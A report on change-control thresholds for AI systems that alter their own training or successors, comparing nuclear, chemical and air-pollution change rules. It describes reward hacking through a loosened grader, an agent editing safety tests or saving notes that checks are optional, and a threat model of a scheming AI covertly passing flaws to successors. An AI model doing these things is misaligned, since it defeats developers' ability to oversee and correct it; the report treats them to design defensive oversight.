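# Change-control thresholds for AI systems that modify their own training or successors

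## Why rules on changes exist, and what AI systems now change in themselves

Change control sorts proposed changes to an approved system into those its operator may make alone and those someone else must review first. The line between them is the change-control threshold. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices, aircraft and power stations have used such rules for decades. AI developers now also face the question of where to set the threshold, because AI systems write much of the code, and do a growing share of the research, used to build their successors.

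The difficulty of regulating changes is easiest to see in a nuclear plant. A regulator approves the plant based on a document that describes its equipment, its procedures and what would happen in an accident. The operator then has to make changes, such as replacing a worn valve with a different model because the original is no longer sold, or rewriting a procedure that confuses the night shift. Each change leaves the plant slightly different from the one the regulator approved. If the regulator reviews every change, staff have to stop work and wait for permission even to move a cable tray. But without any review, after ten years the approved description no longer matches the plant.

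So an operator and its regulator need a way to choose which changes get prior review, in which someone other than the change's maker examines and approves the change before it takes effect. The reviewer may be a regulator, an outside body or an independent group inside the company.

The main model for such a rule is Section 50.59 of the US nuclear regulations. Regulators introduced it in 1962 to let operators make certain changes without prior approval, revised some of its criteria in 1968 and rewrote it in 1999. Operators assess changes against the safety analysis report, in which they describe the plant and show that it is safe. Under the older version, an operator needed approval for any change to the technical specifications in its licence, and for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question": a possible rise in the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction,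 a possible accident or malfunction of a new type, or a reduced margin of safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that carried the new rule, dropped that phrase because it had led people to confuse whether a change is safe with whether it needs approval. A change that needs review may be safe, but it might affect the grounds on which the regulator licensed the plant. Under the 1999 version, an operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of eight criteria.

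### How AI systems come to alter training

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer runs a program that has the model predict what comes next in a text, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring output more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics to one form of this later stage, in which a program can check whether each answer is right.

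A model's behaviour comes from the data, the grader and the training code together, and engineers don't write it line by line. Changing any of the three therefore changes the model, often in ways that can't be seen until the training has run.

An AI system can change this process in several ways, including by writing the training code. Whenever Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, releases a model, it gives that model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The model can make unnoticed changes to anything the checks don't cover.

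An AI system can also write practice problems for the training data or remove examples it rates as poor. It can write the grader or serve as one, in which case the next model learns to satisfy a standard that includes the system's mistakes.

AI systems can also influence their training or successors less directly, through experiments, which change nothing until someone acts on the results. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents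 designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models. This matters for change control because a developer who had adopted the method based on the small trial would not have got the same results.

Some AI systems can also change their harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. An agent that can edit its own instruction file can change how it behaves the same day, without any training or change to its weights.

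A self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system proposes or makes to its own weights, instructions, tools, memory or training. A successor is a later model whose training an earlier one helped to shape. Both terms apply even when people take part. For example, if an agent suggests an edit to its own instructions and an engineer accepts it after a glance, that is a self-modification.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Anthropic applies it to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company's Jack Clark says each Claude could then build the next without human involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines the term as a loop in which a system improves itself and then uses the improved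 version to make further improvements. Other companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, according to Associated Press reporting in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that this weaker kind has been going on for years, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the next. The weaker kind alone is reason enough to have rules on changes now.

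### How much of the work AI systems do

The most quoted figure is Claude's share of the code merged, or accepted, into Anthropic's shared codebase. It was more than 80% as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers the whole codebase, including much code unrelated to training. It also measures the volume of code, which can grow faster than productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

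Staff impressions are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, made a similar criticism of a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

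In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more systematic measure of how much AI research AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated each one on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy.

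There are two reasons to be careful with the 26% figure. First, a Claude model assigned the ratings, so an error shared by Claude models could also affect the ratings. Second, the scale has discrete levels, and more than 90% of the work was already at the level of collaboration or above. A modest improvement in the models could therefore move many tasks into "led" at once, and the jump from under 1% may look more sudden than the underlying change.

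OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish a research task without human help. The figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. A rule that assumed a single error rate for all AI-made changes would be wrong about most of them.

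METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

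The share of that speed-up that comes from AI is even less certain. METR guesses about 80%. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, Anthropic would be moving at around 1.2 times its old pace without its AI tools. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Still, if the central estimate is close to right, an annual review now has to cover about two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

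A change rule requires knowing how many changes to a successor's training an AI system proposed and how many of those took effect. None of the numbers above measures exactly this, but they make it unlikely that the answer is small.

### How a flaw passes to a successor

The main reason to treat changes to training as more than ordinary software maintenance is that a flawed model, unlike a badly chosen valve, may help build its replacement.

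The flaw can arise without bad intent. Suppose a model writes a grader that gives full marks to any program that passes the visible tests, even by cheating. Training with that grader makes the successor more likely to cheat. If the successor then writes the next graders, it will be worse at recognizing cheating, and it may also help write the tests that people rely on to catch the problem. A reviewer who compares each step only with the one before can find nothing wrong.

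Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers a worse case, in which the system passes on its flaw deliberately. Apollo, a group that studies deception in AI systems, sets three conditions. The developer uses the system for AI research. The system is highly capable, though Apollo does not assume that it executes every action perfectly or escapes detection. The system also schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals at odds with its developer's. The case of the cheating grader requires only the first condition and a mistake. Because a scheming system hides its intentions, a developer could use one to work on the next model without knowing it. Apollo based the map on published threat scenarios and its own expertise, and does not claim that the events it describes have happened.

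Salvaggio doubts that there is much of a "self" in any of this. He argues that today's AI agents are many copies running on the same training, and that in a closed loop, without variety from outside, they converge and repeat themselves. He points to a study in which researchers gave agents the questions behind papers that human scientists had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet published, and had those scientists grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but could not take in feedback, or recognise that an approach had failed and start over. He adds that METR's figures come from benchmarks with answers that a program can check, which is the kind of task that current training improves.

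Anthropic staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session had ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% for its best of April 2026. Because the staff picked moments where they knew the researcher had chosen poorly, the results are weak evidence on whether models have better research judgement than people, but they do suggest that models' judgement is getting better.

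Even if Salvaggio is right that no runaway improvement is coming, his argument in one respect strengthens the case for reviewing changes. He argues that every improvement loop depends on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement, and that a loop with too little variety will keep repeating that signal's errors. The grader is such a signal, so someone should review changes to it closely, whether or not the system that proposed them counts as a self.

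### The missing licence

The nuclear comparison has an important limit, because most AI training has no licensing regulator. A nuclear operator that makes a change requiring a licence amendment without getting one has broken the terms on which it may run the plant. For most AI training, no authority has approved a description of the model that a change could depart from, and there is no licence to amend. Company policies and some laws impose duties to test and disclose, and members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator, but none of these is a licence that a change could breach.

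The Institute for Security and Technology finds broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a significant security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. This would give outsiders a much larger role than they have now, but not the power to refuse a change.

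A developer could adopt the nuclear method of sorting changes immediately. For now, it would write its own baseline (the description against which reviewers compare a change) and choose its own reviewers, and if it skipped a review, it would be accountable mainly to itself.

### The example laboratory

This report uses an example laboratory to illustrate the choices with numbers. The laboratory and all its figures are invented. Its AI agents propose 2,000 changes a month to the training of its next model: 1,200 to training code, 500 to data, 200 to experiment settings, 60 to graders and 40 to the harness in which the agents work.

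A reviewer needs eight hours to evaluate one change properly. Reviewing every change would take 16,000 hours a month, or 100 full-time reviewers at 160 hours each. The laboratory has ten reviewers, in a group independent of the training teams, who can evaluate 200 changes a month.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. It also monitors what agents have already done, which is separate from approving changes. In that monitoring, automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and IT之家 reports that only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

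Suppose that 20 of the laboratory's 2,000 monthly changes should be reviewed in advance. If the ten reviewers pick their 200 at random, they will find two of the 20 on average. The other 18 go into the next model unexamined, or 216 a year. Hiring ten more reviewers would raise the number found to four a month. Sorting the changes before review could find far more, but only if the laboratory can identify the baseline for each change.

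## Describing the approved system and deciding what counts as a change

All eight criteria in Section 50.59 refer to the safety analysis report. To judge whether a change makes an accident more likely, an operator has to start from the likelihood in that report. If the report no longer matches the plant, the answer will be wrong however careful the operator is. Applying a threshold therefore requires an accurate baseline and a definition of what counts as a change from it.

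### The nuclear definitions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) currently defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a function the design relies on, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. The NRC first proposed to count every modification, addition or removal. Operators objected that they would have to evaluate trivial additions, so the NRC limited the definition to those with one of these effects.

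Similar work may therefore count as a change in one case and not in another. Fitting an equivalent replacement part isn't a change, but fitting one whose characteristics differ from those in the report may be. Taking a component out of service for maintenance isn't a change either, though the NRC noted that if it stays out long enough, the effect is the same as removing it.

The definition also covers parts that the safety analysis report never mentions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1999 notice gives the example of a pump's bearings. The report may describe only the pump and how it must perform, but new bearings could affect that performance, so the operator has to find out whether they do. A few months earlier, in *List of Questions to be Addressed for Possible Resolution of Key Issues* (1999), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had asked whether changes to such parts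 need a safety evaluation, and whether the report described the plant completely enough.

An operator compares a change with the "facility as described" in the report. This covers the equipment, the requirements it must meet, and the evaluations and evaluation methods that show it will work. The rule treats procedures in a similar way, including the actions and response times that the analysis assumes of the plant's staff. If the analysis assumes that someone closes a valve within ten minutes, a new procedure that takes fifteen is a change, even if the equipment stays the same.

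The NRC's rule treats methods of calculation as part of the facility because an operator could otherwise loosen the analysis first and then show that a hardware change passes. Suppose the approved method predicts that pressure in the reactor building would peak at 50 pounds per square inch in an accident, against a limit of 60. The operator wants to make a modification that would raise the prediction to 63. It first adopts a less cautious method, which predicts 44 for the existing plant, and writes that method into the report. A year later it proposes the modification, and the new method predicts 57. The modified plant passes, though it would fail under the approved method. To prevent this, the rule also has a separate criterion for departures from approved methods.

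The NRC proposed in July 2026 to relax this protection. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, operators could change some methods that previously needed NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking the methods and quantifying their uncertainty. The proposal was evidently not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the executive order that both rules implement.

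### Changes that nobody proposed

A plant can also differ from its description without anyone having decided to change it. NRC inspectors use the term "de facto change" when the plant differs from the safety analysis report and nobody has evaluated the difference. The cause may be a construction error, a staff habit or an unrepaired fault.

*Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) set out when a fault becomes a change. If the necessary equipment still works, an operator may keep running the plant with a broken part until the first reasonable opportunity to fix it. If the plant then shuts down for long enough to make the repair and the operator doesn't make it, the NRC staff would treat the fault as a change to the plant that needs prompt evaluation.

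Prior review makes little sense for something that has already happened, so in 1999 the NRC decided to treat the correction to the report as the proposed change. If the difference between the plant and the report meets one of the criteria, the operator needs approval before it can accept the plant as it is and close the issue.

An operator could also remove the difference by deleting the passage that the plant contradicts. Thompson noted that no established policy covered such deletions. The staff held that operators could remove material only if a change to the plant or its procedures had made it out of date. Without that restriction, an operator could shrink the baseline until very little counted as a change.

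### Millstone

These problems came to light at Millstone, a station with three reactors in Connecticut. At each refuelling, staff move hot fuel from the reactor into a pool of water. The fuel gives off less heat the longer they wait. Unit 1's safety analysis report assumed they would wait 150 hours before moving part of the core and 250 hours before moving all of it.

In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, needed the pool's heat load to order a replacement part. He looked in a safety report and found no calculation for what the plant was actually doing. Time reported in a 1996 cover story that he worked out the pool was receiving almost three times the heat in the analysis. Staff had sometimes moved fuel only 65 hours after shutdown. Skipping the waits saved about two weeks per refuelling, and replacement power cost $500,000 a day, so each early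 start saved about $7 million.

NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999) is a notice of violation for the timing of core unloading during refuellings from 1974 to 1991. In ten of them, staff began moving the full core before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those, before 150 hours. Northeast had not evaluated these early starts. The NRC found nothing in the report that clearly limited how often the plant could unload whole cores, and it encourages the practice as a way to reduce risk during shutdowns, though Time magazine had presented its routine use as the main abuse.

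The pool never exceeded its temperature limit, because staff connected a second cooling system to it. But they had no approved procedure for this, and in most of these refuellings the pool's own heat exchangers could not have removed all the heat. In 1988 Northeast also asked permission to store more fuel in the pool, citing an analysis that assumed waits of 150 and 250 hours. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the request asked whether the plant really waited that long, so Northeast used a wrong baseline to justify a further change.

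On 9 November 1995, after review, the NRC approved the practice, allowing Unit 1 to unload its full core at normal refuellings, subject to new safeguards (NRC 1995). By then, however, inspectors were looking at the rest of the station. Unit 1 had shut down on 4 November for a planned refuelling, and it never restarted. Units 2 and 3 shut down in February and March 1996, after Northeast found faults in safety equipment (Callan 1997, *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station*). Unit 3 did not reopen until July 1998, according to Christianity Today.

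In December 1997 the NRC proposed fines of $2.1 million, the largest in its history (NRC 1997). They covered 17 violations in which Northeast had made changes with inadequate or missing safety evaluations, or had failed to update the report. Replacement power during the shutdown cost over $1 billion, almost 500 times the fines, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. The early fuel moves account for only part of this, since the NRC also found that Northeast had left known faults uncorrected and that some engineers feared retaliation for raising them.

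Northeast's own investigation traced the refuelling problem to the baseline. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) gives the utility's explanation that the safety analysis report contained errors and omissions, and that staff didn't fully understand how the licensing and design documents fitted together. The utility also found that its process for updating the safety analysis report would not have kept the report accurate even if everyone had followed the process exactly.

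Correcting the description was hard. Northeast set out to check 88 systems at Unit 3 and 63 at Unit 2 against their licensing documents. NRC inspectors then examined one Unit 3 system that the company had already checked and found problems Northeast had missed, including passages in the report that didn't match the design. Northeast acknowledged that its review had not tested how systems functioned the way the inspectors had.

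Other plants had similar discrepancies. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that these mattered because the NRC presumed a plant safe if it operated within its approved design. After Millstone, the agency was no longer confident that plants did so, and it required the licensees of all 110 plants to certify that theirs did. It also reviewed Section 50.59 and found that its own staff and the operators read the wording differently. That review led to a proposed rule in 1998 and a final rule in 1999, which defined "change" and "facility" in the rule itself.

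### A baseline for an AI developer

An AI developer can write an equivalent description, but listing the model's weights is not enough, for the same reason that listing pumps and valves wasn't enough at Millstone. The table gives a fuller inventory. A fingerprint, in the first row, is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Item | What the baseline records | An unrecorded change | How it would show |
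|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fingerprint of each file in use, and the training run that produced it | An agent blends in weights from a side experiment | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| Training data | Sources, filters and the share of each kind of text | A new quality filter also removes most examples of refusing harmful requests | The shares shift, and the successor refuses less often |
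| Grader | Its code or model, its instructions, and its scores on a stored set of attempts | The grader starts to ignore tests that crash | Some stored attempts get new scores |
| Training code and settings | Versions, settings and outside software | A speed improvement rounds small numbers to zero | A short reference run gives different errors |
| Harness and memory | Instructions, tools, and the kinds of notes that agents may keep | An agent saves a note that a slow check is optional | Logs show fewer runs of the check |
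| Permissions | The files, machines and accounts that each agent can reach | An engineer grants access to the grader for one job and forgets to withdraw it | A test login succeeds where it should fail |
| Safety tests | Questions, scoring method, number of attempts and pass mark | An agent swaps out questions that often time out | An old model gets a new score |
| Monitoring | What monitors read, when they raise an alarm and how fast people respond | An engineer raises the alarm level to cut false alarms | Planted incidents go unnoticed |

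Safety tests and monitoring are the easiest rows to leave out because they don't seem to be part of the model. They correspond to the methods of evaluation and the assumed response times in the nuclear rule. A developer that leaves them out can loosen a test and then pass a worse model.

Comparing files will catch many of these changes, but not all. Suppose the grader sends each attempt to another company's model, and that company updates its model. The developer's files stay the same, but the scores change. This is a de facto change, and the developer would find it only by regularly rescoring the stored attempts. Updates to other outside software can cause the same problem.

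Memory is harder to describe because agents write to it in normal operation. A baseline that listed its contents would be out of date within a day. The developer can instead specify which kinds of notes agents may keep and which tasks may use them, and sample the notes to check whether they stay within those limits.

At Millstone, Northeast's staff wrote down one practice and followed another for 17 years. A developer can largely avoid this mismatch by having a program generate the description from the training run itself, listing the files, settings and permissions actually in use. The description would still need functional tests like those in the last column, because even a perfect list of files doesn't show that a safety test catches anything.

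### When the change is to the standard of judgement

The inventory shows where a change happens, but some items affect what happens next more than others. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) sorts self-modification into four regimes by what the system alters. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it can help classify changes but not estimate how often they cause harm.

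In Koch's fixed regime, the system acts without altering its own organisation, as when a model answers a question without changing its weights. The local regime covers changes to low-level rules, such as training that changes the weights but not the training program or the grader. In the structural regime, the system alters a control rule or the mechanism that makes the changes, for instance by rewriting the training program. The evaluative regime covers changes to the criterion for deciding which changes to keep, such as the grader.

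Whether any of these counts as *self*-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Koch says that a model trained by an outside program has been modified but hasn't modified itself. If the system includes the training program, the same event may count as self-modification. Koch finds few uncontroversial AI examples of the evaluative regime, partly because designers usually control the criterion. A laboratory whose agents propose edits to graders comes closer to being an example, though people may still have the final say.

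The evaluative regime needs separate treatment because changes to it are harder to check. If an agent alters the training program, a reviewer can compare the old and new models by scoring both with the same grader. But if the agent alters the grader, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. If reviewers use the old criterion to approve the new one, the approval is only as good as the old criterion. If they use some other criterion, someone has to state what it is and how it relates to the old one. Either way, they need a standard that stays fixed while they make the judgement.

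The NRC had reached much the same position from practical experience when it included methods of analysis in its definition of the facility. For an AI developer, the simplest precaution is to keep the old grader and score the same attempts with both the old and new graders.

### One grader edit under two baselines

At the example laboratory, the model writes programs and a grader runs them against hidden tests. If a program passes the visible examples but fails a hidden test, the grader marks it as cheating. A test that takes more than ten seconds counts as a failure. Slow machines sometimes cause good programs to fail, so an agent proposes that the grader skip slow tests instead of counting them as failures. The laboratory uses the same grader in its safety test, which allows cheating in at most 5% of 1,000 attempts.

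Under a narrow baseline, the laboratory describes only the weights, the training data and the 5% limit. The agent logs its edit as "timeout fix", and the edit changes nothing covered by the description. The laboratory therefore doesn't count it as a change, and nobody reviews it.

Under the full baseline, the entry lists changes to the grader and the safety test. It must also include new scores for 100 stored attempts that people have confirmed as cheating. The old grader catches 96 of them and the new one catches 80. The 16 newly missed attempts are programs that return hard-coded answers to the visible examples and stall on every other input.

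Suppose the edit goes ahead anyway. The current model cheats in 50 of the 1,000 attempts, and the old grader catches 48, for a score of 4.8%. The successor trains with a grader that rewards stalling, and it cheats in 60. The new grader catches 80% of those, or 48, so the score is still 4.8%. The old grader would have caught about 58 and put the successor over the limit. These figures assume that the successor uses the same mix of tricks as the current model. In practice it would probably learn to stall more often, and the new grader would miss even more of the cheating.

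A laboratory with the narrow baseline would see two identical scores and conclude that cheating had not increased. With the full baseline, it would find the problem before training began, but it would also have far more changes to review. The narrow description would cover only the 500 data changes among the laboratory's 2,000 monthly proposals. The full description would cover all 2,000, which is ten times as many as the laboratory's reviewers can evaluate.

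## Screening out the changes that need no full evaluation

Nuclear operators handle a large volume of changes in two steps. The first, screening, quickly removes changes that could not meet any of the eight criteria in Section 50.59. The remaining changes go to evaluation, a written test against those criteria. Engineers say a change "screens in" if it goes on to evaluation and "screens out" if it doesn't. At the example laboratory, screening has to remove nine changes in ten without removing the few that matter.

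### What a nuclear screener asks

The screener asks whether a change could adversely affect a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the plant will perform it. A design function is roughly a job that the accident analyses in the safety analysis report rely on, or one that supports such a job.

The operator's own engineers do the screening. They first establish through ordinary engineering work that the change is safe, so they screen it only to decide whether the NRC might have to approve it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a final draft that the industry's trade association sent to the NRC for endorsement, includes examples. In one, an operator replaces the bolts on a rupture disk, a plate that bursts at a set pressure. The new bolts are made of a different material and have fewer threads,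 but they are just as strong. The disk still bursts at the same pressure, so the change screens out.

In another example, a plant moves from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, so staff walk their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis report assumes that someone on a round would find a certain kind of pipe break within four hours. The change therefore screens in, although it looks like a staffing matter and alters no equipment.

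The screener does not consider how large an adverse effect is. In a standard example from the industry's guidance, a backup diesel generator starts in 10 seconds, and the plant's analysis assumes a start within 12. A new relay that delays the start to 12 seconds screens out, because the analysis still holds. A relay that delays it to 13 seconds screens in, even if the operator has a new analysis showing that the plant would be safe, because judging that analysis is the evaluator's job.

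In 2000 the NRC's staff and the industry disagreed about how much engineering a screener could rely on. The staff proposed that a change should go to evaluation if engineers needed an assessment or a revised analysis to tell whether its effect was adverse. Byrne (2000), in *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1095*, forwarded the industry's draft reply on behalf of a South Carolina utility. The industry argued that nearly every change involves some engineering assessment, so the proposal would end screening. It suggested letting screeners use the engineering work already done, but sending a change to evaluation if the operator had to rerun the safety analyses to show that the plant still met its requirements. The finished guidance, which the NRC endorsed that November, kept the rule about rerunning analyses.

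An operator must document each full evaluation and report to the NRC on the changes it makes after one, but the rule's record-keeping requirements don't cover changes that screen out. The Nuclear Energy Institute advised operators to write down their reasons anyway, in more detail for changes that mattered more to safety, and to keep them with the plant's other papers on the change. If an engineer wrongly screens out a change, it won't appear in the operator's reports to the NRC, so an inspector would have to find it in the plant's own files.

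### Replacement in kind and routine maintenance

US chemical plants use a narrower exemption. Since 1992 a federal workplace safety standard has required employers that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to follow written procedures for changes. The procedures cover the technical basis for a change, its effect on safety and who must authorise it. An employer can skip them for a "replacement in kind", which the standard defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can install a new pump without a review if it meets the old pump's specification. Otherwise the employer's own staff must review the change, even if the new pump is better, but they don't need a regulator's approval.

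This test is quicker than nuclear screening because it requires only comparing a part with a data sheet, not working out what the part does for the rest of the plant. But it relies on whoever wrote the specification. If the specification for a gasket gives its size and pressure rating but not its material, a gasket that dissolves in the plant's solvent counts as a replacement in kind. An AI developer that specified a grader only by the format of its inputs and scores would have the same problem whenever an outside supplier updated the grader's underlying model.

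US air-pollution law exempts ordinary work based on the kind of work it is. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that predated the permit rules for new sources could keep running without such a permit until their owners modified them. The Act defines a modification as any physical or operational change that increases emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" but did not define that phrase.

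A federal appeals court considered the exemption in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990), usually called the WEPCO decision. The company planned to renovate five coal-fired units in Port Washington, Wisconsin, the oldest from 1935, for about $87.5 million. It would replace large worn parts, including steam drums, so that the units could run until about 2010. It argued that replacing old parts with similar ones was routine. The EPA disagreed after weighing the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, and the court upheld that decision. Neither side had found comparable work at another power station. But the court rejected one of the EPA's methods for predicting the increase in emissions, because that method assumed the renovated plant would run continuously at full capacity.

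The five factors gave plant owners little certainty, since the EPA could weigh them differently in each case. In 2003 the EPA added a numerical threshold. Replacing a part with an identical or functionally equivalent one would automatically count as routine if the work cost no more than 20% of what it would cost to replace the whole production unit. The work also could not change the unit's basic design or cause it to exceed its existing emission limits. At a unit that would cost $500 million to replace, an owner could have spent up to $100 million on such work without a permit, even if the plant then ran for more hours and emitted more in total.

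A federal appeals court in Washington blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in *New York v. EPA* (2006). The court held that the Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions, so the EPA could not exempt such changes just because they were cheap.

The 20% threshold was easy to apply, but it measured cost, and Congress had written the law to address emissions. If an AI developer set a similar limit, such as on the lines of code in a change or the computing it uses, the edit that made the grader skip slow tests would escape full evaluation, even though it changed what the successor learned.

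### Software and common-cause failure

Nuclear operators have long argued with the NRC about whether replacing older analogue controls with digital ones should automatically require a full evaluation. Operators want digital controls because the original parts are hard to buy and the new ones are often more reliable. The main worry is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several pieces of equipment meant to back each other up. Analogue controllers tend to wear out at different times, but two digital controllers running the same program share its bugs, so the same input can stop both at once.

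Suppose two controllers each have a one in 100 chance of failing when the plant needs them. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a bug in shared software also stops both controllers one time in 1,000, both fail about 11 times in 10,000, even though each controller alone is hardly less reliable than before.

In December 2016 the industry and the NRC's staff were still working on draft guidance. The Nuclear Energy Institute held that software did not by itself make a change adverse. NRC reviewers wanted to treat software changes as adverse because software slightly raises the chance of failure. They would exempt devices simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states.

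One example in the draft concerned two pumps that feed water to a plant's steam generators. Each had its own analogue controller, and the operator wanted to replace these with two digital controllers running identical software. The industry's text classed the change as not adverse because the safety analysis report already covered the loss of both pumps and both running at full output. An NRC reviewer commented that the change should screen in.

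The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) includes an almost identical example with two pumps and classes the change as adverse, because the shared software could cause a common failure that was not possible before. The evaluator must then decide whether the report already covers the result of that failure.

Under the 2020 guidance, a digital change can still screen out, although most digital changes to redundant safety systems count as adverse. The guidance's exception for simple devices is looser than the one NRC reviewers wanted in 2016. Engineers must be able to test the device comprehensively, but not in every possible combination, and they can also consider its limited scope, the quality of its design process and its service record. One change that screens out is replacing an analogue sensor unit with a digital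 one that sends a single signal through the existing wiring.

Combining equipment can create the same problem as sharing software. If an operator combines the controls for both pumps in one device, the change needs a full evaluation because one failure could now stop both. But an operator can combine a room's temperature controller with its air damper controller and screen the change out. Those two controllers never backed each other up, since the room already loses temperature control if either one fails.

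AI developers have particular reason to worry about failures with a common cause, because copies of one model may write the training code, the tests for that code and the review of both. Suppose a laboratory uses two graders built on different models, and each misses 10% of cheating programs. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of cheating programs get past both. If an agent then replaces the second grader's model with a copy of the first, up to 10% could get past both, or 100 in every 1,000 instead of 10. Different models also make some of the same mistakes, so the rate before the swap would probably be above 1%. The swap should still get a full evaluation, even if the copy is more accurate than the model it replaces.

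### Proposals for sorting AI changes

AI developers have not agreed on a screening question. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology began a project on the subject with an $875,000 grant, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology defines development as recursive when a system uses its improved version to make further improvements.

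The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI systems and "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation. The distinction is based on human involvement, much as Anthropic's is.

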